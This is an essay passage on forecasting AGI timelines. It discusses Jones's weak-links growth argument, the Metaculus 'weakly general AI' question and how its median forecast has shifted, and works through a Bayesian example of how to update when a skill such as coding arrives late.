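Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example close to research taste. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. His conclusion is about economic growth, however, and Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that he accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly. AGI could arrive early, and the factories and power stations the economy needs could still take years to build.

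Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. Growth forecasts also depend on how soon automation is expected. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects it earlier than Jones does and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Someone can agree that the weakest link limits growth and still expect AI companies to strengthen it within a year.

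The weakest part of the argument is therefore the premise that a late skill will stay late. If unreliable code were the only obstacle to automated research, companies would move money, staff and computing power to fixing it, and an AI with superb research taste could help choose the experiments. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, automation similarly produces ideas that lead to more automation.

How much a late skill should worry a forecaster depends on why it is late. Companies might catch up quickly on coding if they had neglected it, but if AI still wrote unreliable code after they had spent billions on it for years, that would suggest more money might not solve the problem. AI companies have worked harder on coding than on any other skill, so a delay in coding would be more worrying than a delay in a skill nobody had tried to teach.

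Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing some of the dangers forward. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering couldn't transform the economy, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. People who use AGI forecasts to prepare for such attacks therefore don't necessarily have more time when a missing skill moves the date back.

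### The "weakly general AI" question

Since January 2020, people have been answering *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) on the forecasting website Metaculus. The milestone, as defined by Anthony (2020), the user who wrote the question, requires a single system that can pass all four of the listed tests.

| Test | Model said to have passed | Difficulty in confirming it |
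|---|---|---|
| A Turing test equivalent to the one for the Loebner silver prize, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation | GPT-4.5 | The judges actively try to expose the machine |
| The Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense with ambiguous pronouns | GPT-3 | It is a different model from the others |
| A score at the 75th percentile of students in the mathematics part of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 | The system's training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams |
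| Exploring all 24 rooms in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None | – |

The claims in the middle column come from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, who concluded in February 2026 that only the video game was left. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported his view and advised readers to check each claim against the original tests. Metaculus hasn't ruled that any one system has passed three of the four tests. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the conversation test is the hardest because it is the only one with an opponent. If so, the game may not be the last obstacle.

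The game is difficult even for programs that specialise in exploration. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that two such programs found the last of the 24 rooms in about 60% of their runs. Successful runs typically took 42 to 43 million frames, or nearly 200 hours at 60 frames a second, which is about twice the limit. Finishing the level isn't enough either, since a player can do that after visiting 15 rooms, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026).

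A general AI model might not pass this test because it explores badly, or only because no company has tried it under the question's rules. In the second case, the missing result would delay the milestone without revealing any weakness in AI.

The table shows how the median forecast changed, with the median for a harder Metaculus question about "general AI", whose tests include robotics.

| Date of forecast | Median for "weakly general AI" | Median for "general AI" |
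|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | July 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| 30 September 2025 | November 2027 | – |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Metaculus median moved sixteen months later between August 2025 and July 2026, but the unmet tests may not be the reason, since the median also moved earlier both before and after that period. It had moved six months earlier between February and August 2025. Seven months of the delay had appeared by the end of September 2025, when the median was 21 November 2027. By October 2026, the median had moved back by almost a year and was slightly earlier than in February 2025.

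These dates don't show why the forecasts changed. People may have learned something about AI, read the rules more strictly, or failed to update old forecasts, and new people also joined. In October 2026, the Metaculus forecast still gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed, so some of the answers were probably out of date. The "key factors" that users had added to Anthony's question a year earlier don't help much, since one of the most popular was AI enrolling at an arts university in Vienna.

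Between October 2025 and October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI became about six weeks earlier, while the median for general AI became more than two and a half years earlier. A forecaster who dated general AI by adding a fixed gap to the weaker milestone would have moved her date by only six weeks. People's reasons for thinking general AI was closer therefore had little to do with when they expected a system to pass the four tests for weakly general AI.

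### How to update when a milestone is missing

Metaculus's definition of weakly general AI requires a system to pass a test on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, so failure on that test can delay the milestone. But the test is almost no evidence of how close AGI is, because hardly any intellectual work involves exploring an Atari game, and passing wouldn't speed up research. At best, it indicates how well AI explores unfamiliar places.

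A forecaster whose expected milestone fails to arrive can therefore start by asking why she included it. If it is a component of AGI, AI still has to acquire it before AGI can arrive. She needs a new estimate of how long the remaining work will take, and that estimate should be shorter if AI's other skills can help.

If the missing milestone was a cause of later progress, the forecaster should ask what people will use in its place. For example, a forecast might have relied on automated coders to run the experiments that teach AI research taste. If AI has learned taste from published experiments instead, it no longer needs automated coders for that purpose. If it hasn't, the work may continue without them, but more slowly. The forecaster has to estimate both how hard the new approach is and how fast it will go, because an easier approach with less help can take longer than a harder one with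 more.

If a skipped milestone was only an indicator of progress, developers don't have to go back and reach it. But it was a worse indicator than the forecaster thought, so she should give less weight to similar milestones, including those that arrived on time. For instance, if AI mastered research without ever doing well on a popular coding benchmark, high scores on that benchmark would no longer be a good reason to expect automated research soon.

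Automated coding is a skill AGI needs, a help to researchers, and evidence about AI's other skills. If an AI develops superb research taste before it can code reliably, it still needs the coding skill, and researchers get excellent advice instead of the help they expected from automated coders. The forecaster also has to decide what this reversed order reveals about AI's other skills, and that can matter more for AGI than coding itself.

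Bayes' rule shows how. Suppose she considers two explanations of AI progress. Under "one general ability", all of AI's skills rise together, so AI seldom develops taste before coding. Under "separate skills", AI learns each skill more or less separately, so that order is less surprising. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | One general ability | Separate skills | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
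| Probability of the explanation before the reversal | 60% | 40% | |
| Chance of seeing taste before coding | 5% | 25% | 13% |
| Probability of the explanation after the reversal | 23% | 77% | |
| Chance of an AI researcher within two years, before | 30% | 15% | 24% |
| Chance of an AI researcher within two years, after | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| Chance of AGI within five years, before | 50% | 15% | 36% |
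| Chance of AGI within five years, after | 80% | 20% | 34% |

To get the new probability of one general ability, she multiplies 60% by 5%, which gives 3%, and divides by the total chance of seeing the reversal, 13%, to get 23%. She then averages the forecasts in the lower rows, weighted by the new probabilities.

The chance of an AI that can do a researcher's whole job almost triples, because only coding is missing. The chance of AGI falls slightly, even though it rises under both explanations. This is because the early arrival of taste makes it much more likely that skills are separate, in which case AI may still have to learn law, medicine and management one at a time. If the forecaster had kept the probabilities of the two explanations at 60% and 40%, she would have raised her estimate for AGI to 56%.

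Whether the reversal raises or lowers the chance of AGI depends on how surprising it is. If the reversal were 15% likely under one general ability, instead of 5%, that explanation would still have a 47% probability afterward, and the chance of AGI would rise from 36% to 48%. With the other numbers unchanged, the reversal lowers the chance of AGI only if it is more than about four times as likely under separate skills as under one general ability.

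She should also find out how the AI acquired its taste. If a company had trained it intensively on research judgement, taste could easily come first under either explanation, so the reversal would do little to distinguish them. Such training could also produce excellent taste without much general ability, so the 80% chance of AGI under the general-ability explanation would be too high. It would help to test the system on skills nobody had trained it for. If it had also become much better at legal reasoning and running a project, general ability would be the more likely explanation, and its unreliable code would probably be temporary.
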